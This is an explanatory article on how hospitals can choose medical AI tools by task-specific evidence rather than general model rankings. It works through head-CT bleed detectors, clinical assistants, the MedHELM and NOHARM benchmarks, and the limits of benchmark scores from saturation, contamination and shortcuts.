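# Choosing AI for medicine by evidence on the task rather than by general model rankings

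## What kinds of AI can a hospital choose from, and what counts as evidence for them?

Medical AI comes in several kinds, which use different data and do different work. Some tools have a single job, such as spotting tumors on mammograms or estimating a patient's risk of a heart attack. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, answer written requests on almost any subject, and many now read images too. General rankings order these models by one overall score across many uses. Doctors and researchers disagree about how much a hospital should rely on such a ranking and how much on evidence about the particular job it has in mind.

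Suppose an emergency department wants AI to help flag bleeding on head CT scans. Bleeding inside the skull kills 35% to 52% of patients within 30 days (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Zero-Shot Multi-modal Large Language Models v.s. Supervised Deep Learning*). The first reader at night is often inexperienced, because trainees and junior radiologists read about half of all after-hours CT examinations (Antulov, Kusk and colleagues, 2026, *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*). Three sellers each offer the department a product. The first is an image classifier that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared for this job. The second is a general-purpose multimodal model, meaning a language model that takes images as well as text. The third is a clinical assistant, a language-model product for clinicians that searches the medical literature.

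### What each tool takes in and puts out

The classifier is the narrowest of the three. Its makers train a neural network to reproduce the marks that radiologists have made on stored CT scans to show bleeding. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) tested three such products on scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. Each product read scans in DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, and returned a verdict and key images with a heatmap or an outline showing the suspected blood. RAPID ICH, which Antulov and colleagues tested in Denmark, sends the suspicious slices back to the hospital's image archive with the label "suspected hemorrhage". It does not name the type of bleed, and its lower limit is 0.4 milliliters of blood.

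A multimodal model such as GPT, Gemini or Claude is not built for one particular task, so the hospital has to describe the task in a written prompt. The model's language component has learned from vast amounts of unlabeled text, as Buess, Keicher and colleagues (2025) explain in *From large language models to multimodal AI*. A second component, the vision encoder, turns an image into numbers that the language component can process, as *Where Are We Now?* describes in a study of head CT. Wang and colleagues took single slices, adjusted the contrast to suit brain tissue and saved each slice as an ordinary image file. They sent each image with a prompt of six questions, which ranged from the part of the brain shown to the treatment the model would recommend, and received the answers in prose.

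That makes the tool flexible, since adding a seventh question takes almost no extra work. But somebody has to turn its written answer into an alert, and a picture file can lose information that the scanner recorded. In *Multimodal GPT-5 for Predicting Poor Functional Outcomes After Intracerebral Hemorrhage*, GPT-5 received scans as JPEGs without pixel spacing or slice thickness, so it could not calculate the true volume of a bleed.

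The best-known clinical assistant is OpenEvidence. EMARKETER, a market research firm, describes it as a search engine for physicians with specific questions about their patients, drawing on about 35 million peer-reviewed pieces. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) reports that a licensing deal adds the full text of the JAMA journals. Such products generally use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first looks up relevant passages and a language model then writes an answer from them. Buess and colleagues point out that this gives a model access to new guidelines without retraining, as long as somebody keeps the database complete. In the emergency department, an assistant of this kind could explain how to reverse a blood thinner in a bleeding patient, but only after somebody has found the bleeding.

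Hospitals also have older tools that use tables of patient data rather than images or text. A risk score adds up points for age, laboratory values and diagnoses. A gradient-boosted tree model combines hundreds of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it. Both produce a probability, and like the image classifier they are conventional tools, made for one prediction or detection job. *Implementing Large Language Models in Health Care* (Li, Fu and Python, 2025), a review of 270 studies of language models in medicine, suggests traditional machine learning as an alternative for predicting disease.

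### How many physicians use them

Physicians have taken up AI quickly, though estimates vary with who conducts the survey and what they ask. Doximity, an online network for physicians, found in November 2026 that more than half of US physicians say they use AI daily (Vaidya, 2026, *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*). In an earlier Doximity report, which pooled answers from 3,151 physicians between March 2025 and January 2026, 37% said they used it daily.

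The most quoted figure for physicians' use of AI is 81%, from the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, describes it as the share of physicians who "use AI in their practices". But the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) reports 81% as the share with any awareness or use. It combines the 72% who have brought at least one AI use into their practice with the 9% who are unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use is summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, compared with 17% for assistive diagnosis.

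Usage logs give a firmer count, but only for one product. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes a study in JAMA that followed 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners on OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. About 52% of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management, and 13.9% concerned diagnosis. The study did not measure whether the answers were right. A French-language commentary, *OpenEvidence* (2026), notes that three of the study's authors work for the company and that the JAMA Network licenses content to it. OpenEvidence itself estimates that 40% of US doctors use the product daily, a figure O'Reilly repeats.

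### Tasks and modalities

A task is a single job with a stated input, output, user and patient group. For example, "flagging any bleeding on an adult's first head CT in the emergency department, so that the on-call radiologist opens that scan sooner" is a task, but "reading head CTs" is too vague. A tool's modality is the type of data it takes as input, which can be free text, images, waveforms such as a heart tracing, or tables of laboratory values and codes.

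Changing any part of a task's definition changes the task, sometimes with a large effect on the results. Wang and colleagues first asked whether a slice showed any bleeding. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025 that Google has long since replaced, caught 54% of the slices with blood, and the best-scoring trained classifier caught 88%. They then used the same images but asked which of five types of bleeding was present. Averaged over the types, the classifier still caught 84%, while Gemini fell to 29%.

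The choice of test patients matters as much. The developers of one commercial head-CT classifier excluded children under seven and patients who had just had surgery from their tests, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Acute Neuroimaging Pathways*, so their results do not cover a children's hospital or a neurosurgical ward. In Denmark, RAPID ICH raised 203 false alarms, and Antulov and colleagues traced 129 of them to thickened membranes around the brain or to calcium deposits. Such deposits become more common with age, and half of the patients were over 67.

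The task also depends on who uses the AI. Antulov and colleagues cite an experiment in which a bleeding detector helped neuroradiologists, other radiologists and doctors with no radiology training, with the last group gaining most. A different output can also require another type of data. The GPT-5 study used head CTs together with tables of clinical data to predict how well patients would function after a bleed. A detector's accuracy is little evidence of how well an AI can make that prediction.

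### The basic measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. MedQA, for example, is a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of medical licensing exams, scored by the share a model gets right. A general ranking combines results from many uses into one order, so a model can move up by getting better at programming.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom a tool flags. In Stockholm, 176 of 3,902 patients had bleeding, and the best of the three classifiers flagged 159 of them, a sensitivity of 90.3%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, which here was 3,687 of 3,726, or 99.0%.

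Day to day, a radiologist notices a tool's positive predictive value, the share of its flags that are right. It was about 80% for that classifier. Predictive value drops when the condition is rarer, even if the tool's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* lists two studies of RAPID ICH. Its flags were right 95.6% of the time in a sample where half of the scans showed bleeding, and 44.7% of the time in a sample where 12% did. In Denmark, where 7.5% of scans showed bleeding, 21.3% of its flags were right. Rarity explains only part of that fall. If the tool had kept its sensitivity and specificity from the first sample, about 62% of its flags in Denmark would have been right. Most of the remaining gap comes from lower specificity.

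The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A coin toss would get 0.5. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reports a pooled value of 0.93 for research algorithms, so the patient with the bleed gets the higher score in about 93 of 100 such pairs. The AUROC covers every possible alarm threshold, but a hospital has to run the tool at one of them. The classifier whose developers left out young children has two preset thresholds, one with a sensitivity of about 90% and one with a specificity of about 90%. Its AUROC is the same at both, but the night shift would see quite different numbers of missed cases and false alarms.

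Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a risk score predicts a 20% chance of dying for each of 100 patients and 20 of them die, the score is well calibrated. If 40 die, it is not, though it may still rank patients correctly by risk and so have a high AUROC.

External validation means testing a tool on patients from places or times not used to build it. The FDA clearance for version 1.0 of RAPID ICH reported a sensitivity of 89.9% and a specificity of 94.3%. Antulov and colleagues measured 87.3% and 74% on 844 emergency scans from the Danish hospital. Their study is external validation for a buyer elsewhere, but for the Danish hospital it was also local validation, which means external validation on the buyer's own patients, equipment and workflow. Even local results go out of date. The maker has since released version 3.0, with better figures in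 its clearance, and the Danish team could not run the two versions side by side.

### A ladder of evidence

Studies of medical AI form a rough ladder, on which the higher rungs come closer to the patient.

1. Exam-style questions. These show whether a model has medical knowledge and can apply it to a tidy written case. They leave open how it copes with an incomplete record or a badly worded question. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, say that most evaluations of clinical AI tools still use exam-style or hypothetical questions.

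2. Tests on real records. Researchers run the tool on stored scans, notes or questions from practice. Feng and colleagues, for instance, used 620 queries that physicians in 30 specialties had typed into OpenEvidence. Such a test shows accuracy on real material, but the details of the set-up can tilt it. Wang and colleagues drew their test slices at random from the same 192 scans that supplied the training slices. Neighboring slices of one patient therefore probably landed on both sides, which flatters the trained classifiers.

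3. Local validation. Here the hospital learns whether the published figures hold for its own patients. On the same Stockholm patients, three cleared classifiers had sensitivities of 61.4%, 63.6% and 90.3%. All three may be slightly high, because nobody re-read the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three tools had called clean.

4. Silent running alongside care. The tool processes live cases while its output stays hidden from the clinicians. This can expose faults that stored data conceal, such as missing images or a slow connection. Antulov and colleagues did not measure how long RAPID ICH took to deliver a flag, and a silent run would supply that number.

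5. Trials with clinicians. These show whether people decide better with the tool than without it. Järlevi and colleagues calculated that the best classifier would lift the on-call reader's sensitivity from 86.4% to 96.0%, on the assumption that the reader accepts every correct flag and dismisses every false one. Only a study with real readers can check that.

6. Trials with patient outcomes. These compare deaths, disability or complications between patients whose clinicians had the tool and patients whose clinicians did not. They answer the question that a hospital ultimately cares about, though a negative result may reflect poor treatment after a correct alert.

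Few products have strong evidence behind them. Järlevi and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 commercial radiology products, only 36 of which had any peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. Bleeding detectors have good accuracy figures, but *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Detection of Intracranial Haemorrhage* rates the certainty of the evidence as low, mainly because of how the studies selected patients and how much their results differed. There is less evidence for clinical assistants. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, and the company updates the product continuously, so each study describes a version that may no longer be available.

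*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) quotes two researchers who differ on whether every tool needs evidence that it improves patient outcomes. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT says there is too little evidence to conclude that any of these systems does so, and wants much more research. Adam Rodman, a physician who directs AI programs at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education, regards OpenEvidence as reference material and doubts that anyone expects a reference work to change outcomes by itself. Rodman's argument is reasonable for looking up a drug dose, but much weaker for a tool that sets the order in which a radiologist opens scans, because failing to flag an urgent scan can directly delay treatment.

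### Two forms of the claim

The claim that hospitals should choose AI by task has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that a general ranking is not enough, so a buyer also needs evidence on the task. The strong form is that a ranking is irrelevant because it does not help predict how a model will do on the task.

The emergency department's choice gives the weak form some support, because a general ranking of language models doesn't include a head-CT classifier and so can't compare the three offers. Rodman's use of OpenEvidence for simple lookups and a general-purpose model for second opinions on tricky cases also fits the weak form. Gilles Frydman, a founder of early online patient communities, comes close to the strong form, telling Spichak that a study comparing such models on benchmarks "doesn't correlate or even relate to real care". In Ghassemi's experience, however, general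 models that become large enough often beat smaller bespoke ones.

The review by Li and colleagues found no generalist clinical model that works across a wide range of tasks. But GPT-4, the leading general-purpose model for much of the period, performed best in at least one study for 30 of 56 clinical subtasks. GPT-4 had an advantage in this count because researchers tested it often, and only 24 of the 270 studies reported negative results.

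The strong form is wrong if models near the top of a general ranking usually beat those near the bottom on medical tasks, even by a modest margin. The weak form is wrong only if the top-ranked model is consistently the best choice, or close to it, across many tasks, even when compared with conventional tools.

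## How well does a model's general ranking predict its performance on a medical task?

A general ranking predicts medical performance fairly well across models that range from weak to strong, but much less well among the strongest few. Much of the evidence comes from two benchmarks with roots at Stanford University, MedHELM and NOHARM. Their developers compared the results with several general measures. LMArena ranks models by the votes of people who compare two unlabeled answers to the same request. HELM, a Stanford project, ranks them on a large set of automatic tests. GPQA-Diamond is a benchmark of graduate-level science questions whose scores AI developers often cite as a sign of general ability.

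### MedHELM's 121 tasks

In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) began with a list of tasks that language models might do in health care. After 29 clinicians from 14 specialties commented on a draft, the list had 121 tasks in 22 subcategories and five categories. The team then assembled 37 benchmarks, 13 of them new. It keeps 14 of the 37 private, partly so that developers cannot train models on them.

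Each of the 22 subcategories has at least one benchmark, but 15 have only one, and the 37 benchmarks are too few to test each of the 121 tasks separately. The only benchmark under "scheduling resources and staff" tests whether a model can determine from a patient's notes if the patient is eligible for hospice care, so a hospital that wants help with its staff rota would learn little from it.

The team tested nine models from 2024 and early 2025. A program checked the answers to questions that had a fixed answer, and three language models graded free-text output for accuracy, completeness and clarity. All scores run from 0 to 1.

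| Model | Win rate | Average score | Patient communication | Clinical notes | Decision support | Research | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| o3-mini | 66% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63% | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63% | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
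| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 43% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 23% | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

Scores are highest for patient communication, from 0.76 to 0.89, and lowest for administration, from 0.53 to 0.63. Part of that gap may come from how the benchmarks are scored. The administration benchmarks all have fixed answers, while several of the communication benchmarks rely on graders, and a grade of four out of five is not equivalent to getting 80% of answers right.

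Comparing models within a column is safer. GPT-4o mini ranked seventh of nine overall, but on administration it matched both leaders and cost less than half as much to evaluate.

### How win rates work

Bedi and colleagues calculated each model's win rate by comparing its score on every benchmark with each rival's score. The model with the higher score wins the comparison, and a tie counts as a win for both. With eight rivals and 37 benchmarks, each model has 296 comparisons. DeepSeek R1's win rate of 66% means it won about 195 of them.

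A model's win rate doesn't reflect how much it wins by. GPT-4o, for example, has a slightly higher average score than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.74 against 0.73) but a lower win rate (58% against 63%).

| Task | Model A | Model B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit notes | 0.86 | 0.84 | A |
| Replies to patients | 0.88 | 0.87 | A |
| Discharge instructions | 0.84 | 0.82 | A |
| Literature summaries | 0.75 | 0.74 | A |
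| Billing codes | 0.40 | 0.70 | B |

If model A beats model B on four of five tasks, A has a win rate of 80%. A hospital that wants billing codes should still choose B if that is the one task B wins. B may also have the higher average score, for example 0.79 against A's 0.75. If a model C that does worse than both on every task is added, A's win rate rises to 90% and B's rises from 20% to 60%, although neither model has changed. A win rate therefore depends on the other models in the comparison, so win rates from different sets of models are not comparable.

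MedHELM's EHRSHOT benchmark gives a model a patient's coded history and asks whether some event will follow, such as readmission within 30 days. DeepSeek R1, which tied for first overall, scored 0.22, the lowest of the nine models. GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 0.91. That score doesn't show that GPT-4o mini predicts readmission well, because if the event is rare, a model can score well by almost always answering no. But DeepSeek R1 did worse than random guessing, which would score about 0.5 on yes-or-no questions, and a buyer could not have learned this from its overall rank.

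The two leading models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, each came first or tied for first on only 12 of the 37 benchmarks when scores are compared to two decimal places. On each of the other 25, a buyer who picked DeepSeek R1 for its win rate would have passed over at least one model that did better.

### The same models on general rankings

Bedi and colleagues also looked up the ranks of six of the nine models on LMArena and HELM, and converted them to percentiles because the rankings differ in size. DeepSeek R1 was at the 93rd percentile on LMArena and the 100th on MedHELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash was at the 86th on LMArena but the 44th on MedHELM, and GPT-4o was at the 80th and the 56th. The team concluded that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict performance on medical tasks.

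Those falls are less dramatic than they look, because LMArena's list had 224 models, many of them weak, while MedHELM had only nine, nearly all of them strong. If nine models held places 37 to 45 on LMArena and finished in the same order on MedHELM, the last of them would drop from the 80th percentile to the 11th, even though the general ranking had predicted the medical one perfectly.

It is fairer to compare the order of the six models with one another.

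| Model | Place among the six on LMArena | Place among the six on MedHELM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 6 |
| o3-mini | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 5 |

GPT-4o ranked last of the six models on LMArena but one place higher on MedHELM. Its percentile on MedHELM was also five points higher than on HELM. Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on medical tasks than its general ranking suggested, while o3-mini did much better.

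The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.54, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only six models, a random order would match at least this well about 15 times in 100. MedHELM is therefore weak evidence of how misleading general rankings are, though it is good evidence that the best model changes from task to task.

### Newer models on MedHELM

OpenAI's models later took the top two places on the MedHELM leaderboard. On February 5, 2026, GPT-5 had a win rate of 0.703 and o4-mini had 0.697, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a forecasting question sponsored by the drug company Roche. o4-mini is a smaller, cheaper model released four months before GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship, but its win rate was less than one percentage point lower. These results don't show that GPT-5 outperforms DeepSeek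 R1, which earlier had a win rate of 0.66, because the set of models being compared had changed. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* lists 13 models in version 4.0.0 and marks the exam questions as saturated, meaning that leading models score too high for the test to separate them.

The HELM project, which hosts the leaderboard, went into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, and plans no new evaluations for its official leaderboards, according to systems-analysis.ru's *HELM Benchmark*. Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* says new versions of the software will have no fixed schedule. A hospital choosing among models released since the summer will have to find results elsewhere or run the public benchmarks itself. A full run in the original study cost between $805 and $1,850 per model.

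Another Stanford medical ranking, HAI's *MedArena*, gave a different order. It works like LMArena but takes votes only from clinicians. By April 2025, more than 300 clinicians had cast over 1,200 votes on 11 models, and they clearly preferred Google's Gemini models to GPT-4o. On MedHELM, both Gemini models ranked below GPT-4o. The two rankings may have used different versions of the models, and MedArena measures which answers clinicians prefer, while MedHELM checks the answers. Still, a buyer can't assume that a medical ranking is enough to choose a model.

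### How NOHARM measures harm

Unlike MedHELM, which covers many tasks thinly, NOHARM covers one task in depth, advising a primary care doctor who has a question for a specialist. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) drew on 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a doctor had written to a specialist about a patient and the specialist had replied based on the patient's records. The researchers selected 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed minor details to protect the patients' identities. They kept much of the mess of real questions, including irrelevant facts and missing context, though reviewers added details where a case would otherwise have been impossible to judge.

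For each case, eight language models proposed both good and bad things a doctor might do. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a particular blood test or starting a drug at a stated dose. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated each action without seeing one another's ratings. They used a scale from 1 to 9:

- A rating of 7 to 9 means that the doctor should take the action, so a model that leaves it out makes an error of omission.
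- A rating of 1 to 3 means that the doctor should not take it, so a model that recommends it makes an error of commission.
- A rating of 4 to 6 means that the action is debatable, and a model does no harm either way.

The further an action's rating is from 5, the worse the error. Leaving out an action rated 9 is a severe error, while leaving out one rated 7 is a mild error. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed. For a simple urinary infection, a good plan might include a urine test, a standard antibiotic and advice on when to come back. Recommending opioids or a trip to the emergency room would count against the model.

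The December 2025 version of the study scored models on three measures. Safety falls as harmful errors add up, with a moderate error counting five times as much as a mild one and a severe error 25 times as much. Completeness measures how much of the appropriate care a model recommends. Restraint, which is close to precision in statistics, falls when a model recommends actions that the experts did not endorse. A model that recommends more will usually miss less but also include more that is unnecessary, so higher Completeness tends to come with lower Restraint. Safety was highest at intermediate levels of Restraint.

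### What a correlation of 0.64 means

Wu and colleagues then compared these measures with outside benchmarks. Safety correlated with LMArena at r = 0.64 and with GPQA-Diamond at r = 0.61, but no outside benchmark correlated significantly with Completeness.

A correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. LMArena scores account for about 41% of the variation in Safety scores (0.64 × 0.64 ≈ 0.41), and GPQA-Diamond scores account for about 37%.

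If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, this figure means that a buyer who picks the model with the higher LMArena score from a random pair would get the safer one about 72% of the time. Choosing at random would get the safer one 50% of the time.

The non-significant result for Completeness does not show that the correlation is zero. With 30 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to pass the usual significance test, and more if the researchers are testing several benchmarks at once, so the test could have missed a modest link. A weak link is also plausible. Omissions such as failing to mention a follow-up appointment are the main danger in a consultation, but they don't lower a model's score on an exam that only requires picking the best of four or five answers.

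### The July 2026 revision

In July 2026 Wu and colleagues published a revision. They added 1,000 variants of the cases, tested 45 language models and four clinical assistants, and ran a randomized study with physicians. They also replaced the three measures with a single main score, the severity-weighted F1. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of a model's recommendations that experts thought appropriate, and recall, the share of appropriate actions that the model recommended. Serious errors count more in both. The harmonic mean stays low if either value is low, so a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 gets 0.72, rather than the ordinary average of 0.75.

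The correlations of 0.64 and 0.61 were calculated using the older Safety measure and an older set of models, so they may not hold for the new scores.

In the main group of 20 language models and four assistants, the share of cases with a potentially severe error ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The researchers acknowledge that the scoring is strict, because a model gets no credit for a step it implies but does not state.

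The prompt's wording also changed the scores. When the researchers told models to be complete, the general-purpose models improved and the clinical assistants got worse. The clinical assistants still did better as a group under every prompt, but the gap between any two products depends partly on the wording.

### Two companies, one benchmark

The makers of two of the four assistants have advertised their results, and on a quick reading both seem to have won. On July 28, the medical reference company AMBOSS published *Independent benchmark* (2026), which says its assistant LiSA "ranks #1 again". On October 19, Phull (2026) reported favorable results for Doximity Ask in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*.

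| | AMBOSS | Doximity |
|---|---|---|
| Version of NOHARM | July 2026 revision | The expanded benchmark of 1,100 scenarios |
| Measure | Severity-weighted F1 of 86.15%; potential for severe harm in 2.9% of cases | None named, and no score given |
| Compared with | OpenEvidence, Doximity Ask and Glass Health, as well as general-purpose models | General-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 |
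| Claim | First overall | Ahead of the general-purpose models |

The claims are compatible, because Doximity Ask can beat every general-purpose model and still finish behind LiSA. Phull, Doximity's chief medical officer, does not say that Doximity Ask came first overall or mention any other clinical assistant.

AMBOSS's claim is accurate about the order, but Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in error rates among the four assistants. With only 100 underlying cases, chance could explain which one ranked first. The evidence supports putting all four on a short list for this kind of consultation, but it gives a hospital little reason to prefer LiSA to the other three. It does not cover image reading or inpatient care.

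### The argument from general capability

A serious argument for trusting general rankings is that most medical text tasks draw on the same abilities, such as understanding a long document, following instructions, recalling facts and reasoning from them. A model that improves at these abilities should improve at nearly every task that depends on them. Testing every model on every task is also expensive, and by the time a study appears, the models it tested are often out of date.

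*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), the broadest comparison of recent models, gives this argument some support. It tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks. On the 19 benchmarks with checkable answers, average win rates rose steadily with model size, from 0.37 for the smallest models to 0.55 for the large open ones. The leading companies' commercial models averaged 0.65 and took the first five places, all with general-purpose models.

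A correlation of 0.64 is a respectable result for a ranking that was not designed for medicine. If the scores follow a bell curve, a buyer who takes the top LMArena model out of 20 has an expected gain in Safety over a random pick that is 64% of the gain from knowing the safest model in advance. The true correlation may be stronger, because both scores contain random error, which pulls a correlation toward zero. If 10% of the variation in each score were noise, an observed 0.64 would correspond to a true value of about 0.71.

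A correlation also weakens when the models being compared have similar scores. Height helps predict who is good at basketball among adults in general, but it helps far less among professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Similarly, if LMArena and Safety scores correlate at 0.64 across a set of models, the correlation drops to about 0.38 in a group whose LMArena scores are half as spread out, even if general ability relates to safety in the same way.

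Studies like MedHELM's compare a handful of strong models, so they are bound to find a looser match between general rank and medical performance than a wider study would. That weakens the case against rankings, but rankings are still of limited use to a hospital. Its suppliers will mostly offer recent, strong models, and a small difference in rank means little within that narrow range. In the December version of NOHARM, the six models with the fewest severe errors were statistically indistinguishable.

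Wu and colleagues also found evidence that strong models' mistakes only partly overlap. When they had models review one another's advice, teams that mixed models from several companies did better than models that reviewed their own work. If each model could handle every medical task that weaker models could, a weaker reviewer would have nothing to add.

In Medmarks, even a ranking built from medical questions was a bad way to choose a single winner for a different kind of medical work, though it made a good short list. Twelve models have published scores on both its checkable tasks and its open-ended ones, where language models grade free-text answers. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is roughly 0.5 across all twelve models, but about −0.1, effectively no relationship, among the eight that scored highest on the checkable tasks. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable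 tasks and eighth on the open-ended ones. The two models that did best on the open-ended tasks, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1, were both in the top five on the checkable ones, so a buyer who tested those five on the actual job would have found them.

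## Why can a high score on a medical benchmark mislead?

A medical benchmark is closer to a hospital's work than a general ranking is, but a high score can still mislead a buyer. The questions may be too easy to separate good models, or the answers may have been in the models' training data. Some questions contain clues that let a model answer correctly without solving the hard part. Even without these problems, the benchmark may test a different task from the hospital's, count harmless and dangerous errors equally, or depend on graders who disagree.

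### Saturation

In September 2026 OpenEvidence announced that its new model Darwin had answered all 660 questions in a MedQA test correctly. For comparison, TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives scores of 99.7% for Claude Fable 5, 99.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 99.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which are general-purpose models. They missed about two, five and six questions respectively.

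If two equally good models differ on only two questions, there is a 50% chance that the same model gets both right, so Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5 is no evidence that it is better. With six questions, the chance is about 3%, so Darwin's six-question lead over GPT-5.6 Sol may be real. But that lead is less than one percentage point on a test of exam knowledge, which is too small to outweigh any difference on the hospital's own task. A perfect score doesn't rule out errors either, because a model that gets one question in 220 wrong on average would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 660 right. If the answer key contains a mistake, a model with a perfect score gave the same wrong answer.

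Darwin is also a research preview, open only to institutional partners and researchers. Doctors who use OpenEvidence will get a faster model, Osler, by default, and a hospital can't assume that Osler would score the same. The epidemiologist Adam Kucharski recalls in *Benchmark bickering* that the company had already announced a perfect score on the US licensing exam in 2025. Yet in a later Nature Medicine study, OpenEvidence got 89.6% on licensing-exam questions, according to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The questions and the product version may have differed, so scores on "the licensing exam" aren't necessarily comparable.

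### Contamination

Developers train language models on huge collections of web pages, which include benchmarks because researchers usually publish their questions and answers so that others can repeat the test. Removing the published file from the training data isn't always enough, because the same material may appear elsewhere. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) explains that VQA-RAD, a set of questions about radiology images, draws on a free online database called MedPix. A developer could filter out VQA-RAD and still train on the original cases.

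If the training data is public, researchers can search it for strings of words from the test. The largest AI companies keep theirs secret, so outsiders have to examine the model instead, for example by giving it the first half of a question and checking whether it completes the rest word for word. Benchmark makers can also put a canary string, a random code that appears nowhere else, into their files. Developers can then leave any page that contains the code out of training, and a model that recites it has almost certainly trained on the file. Researchers can also test a model only on cases written after its training data ends.

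Each method of checking whether a model has seen the test questions misses some cases. A word search won't find a translated or reworded question, and the canary string, a marker added to identify benchmark text, is lost when somebody copies a question without it. A model can also learn an answer without being able to recite the question. Even clear evidence of exposure doesn't show how many points the model gained from it. OpenEvidence objected to the Nature Medicine study partly on the grounds that its rivals had seen common benchmark questions and answers, but that alone can't show how much of their lead came from memory. Asadi and colleagues found that models did significantly better when the prompt merely named the dataset, which is a subtler sign of exposure.

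Tools that search the literature may also find the source of a question during the test. To check for this, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, repeated their analysis of 200 radiology questions using only the 169 that shared no source material with the reference site their tools searched. The general pattern held. However, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, examined 56 medical benchmarks and found that the makers of 49 had done nothing about contamination.

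### Shortcuts

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen without using the skill the test is meant to measure. For example, cough and fever often occur with pneumonia, so a model may choose pneumonia from the written history and ignore the chest X-ray.

In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft looked for such shortcuts by removing the images from two benchmarks built on cases from the medical journals JAMA and NEJM. They also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer from the text alone. Each question had five options, so blind guessing would get 20% right.

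| Model | JAMA with images | JAMA without | NEJM with images | NEJM without | 175 image-dependent questions with images | The same 175 without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | 80.9% | 67.6% | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 74.9% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 67.4% | 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8% | 82.7% | 80.9% | 67.0% | 61.7% | 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 78.4% | 75.9% | 66.5% | 58.9% | 33.7% |
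| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 68.9% | 66.9% | 37.3% | 46.3% | 3.4% |

GPT-5 scored less than four points lower on the JAMA benchmark without the images. A doctor can also often reach a diagnosis from a good written history, so the small drop isn't necessarily a fault in the model. But a hospital that wants help reading images would learn very little from the JAMA score.

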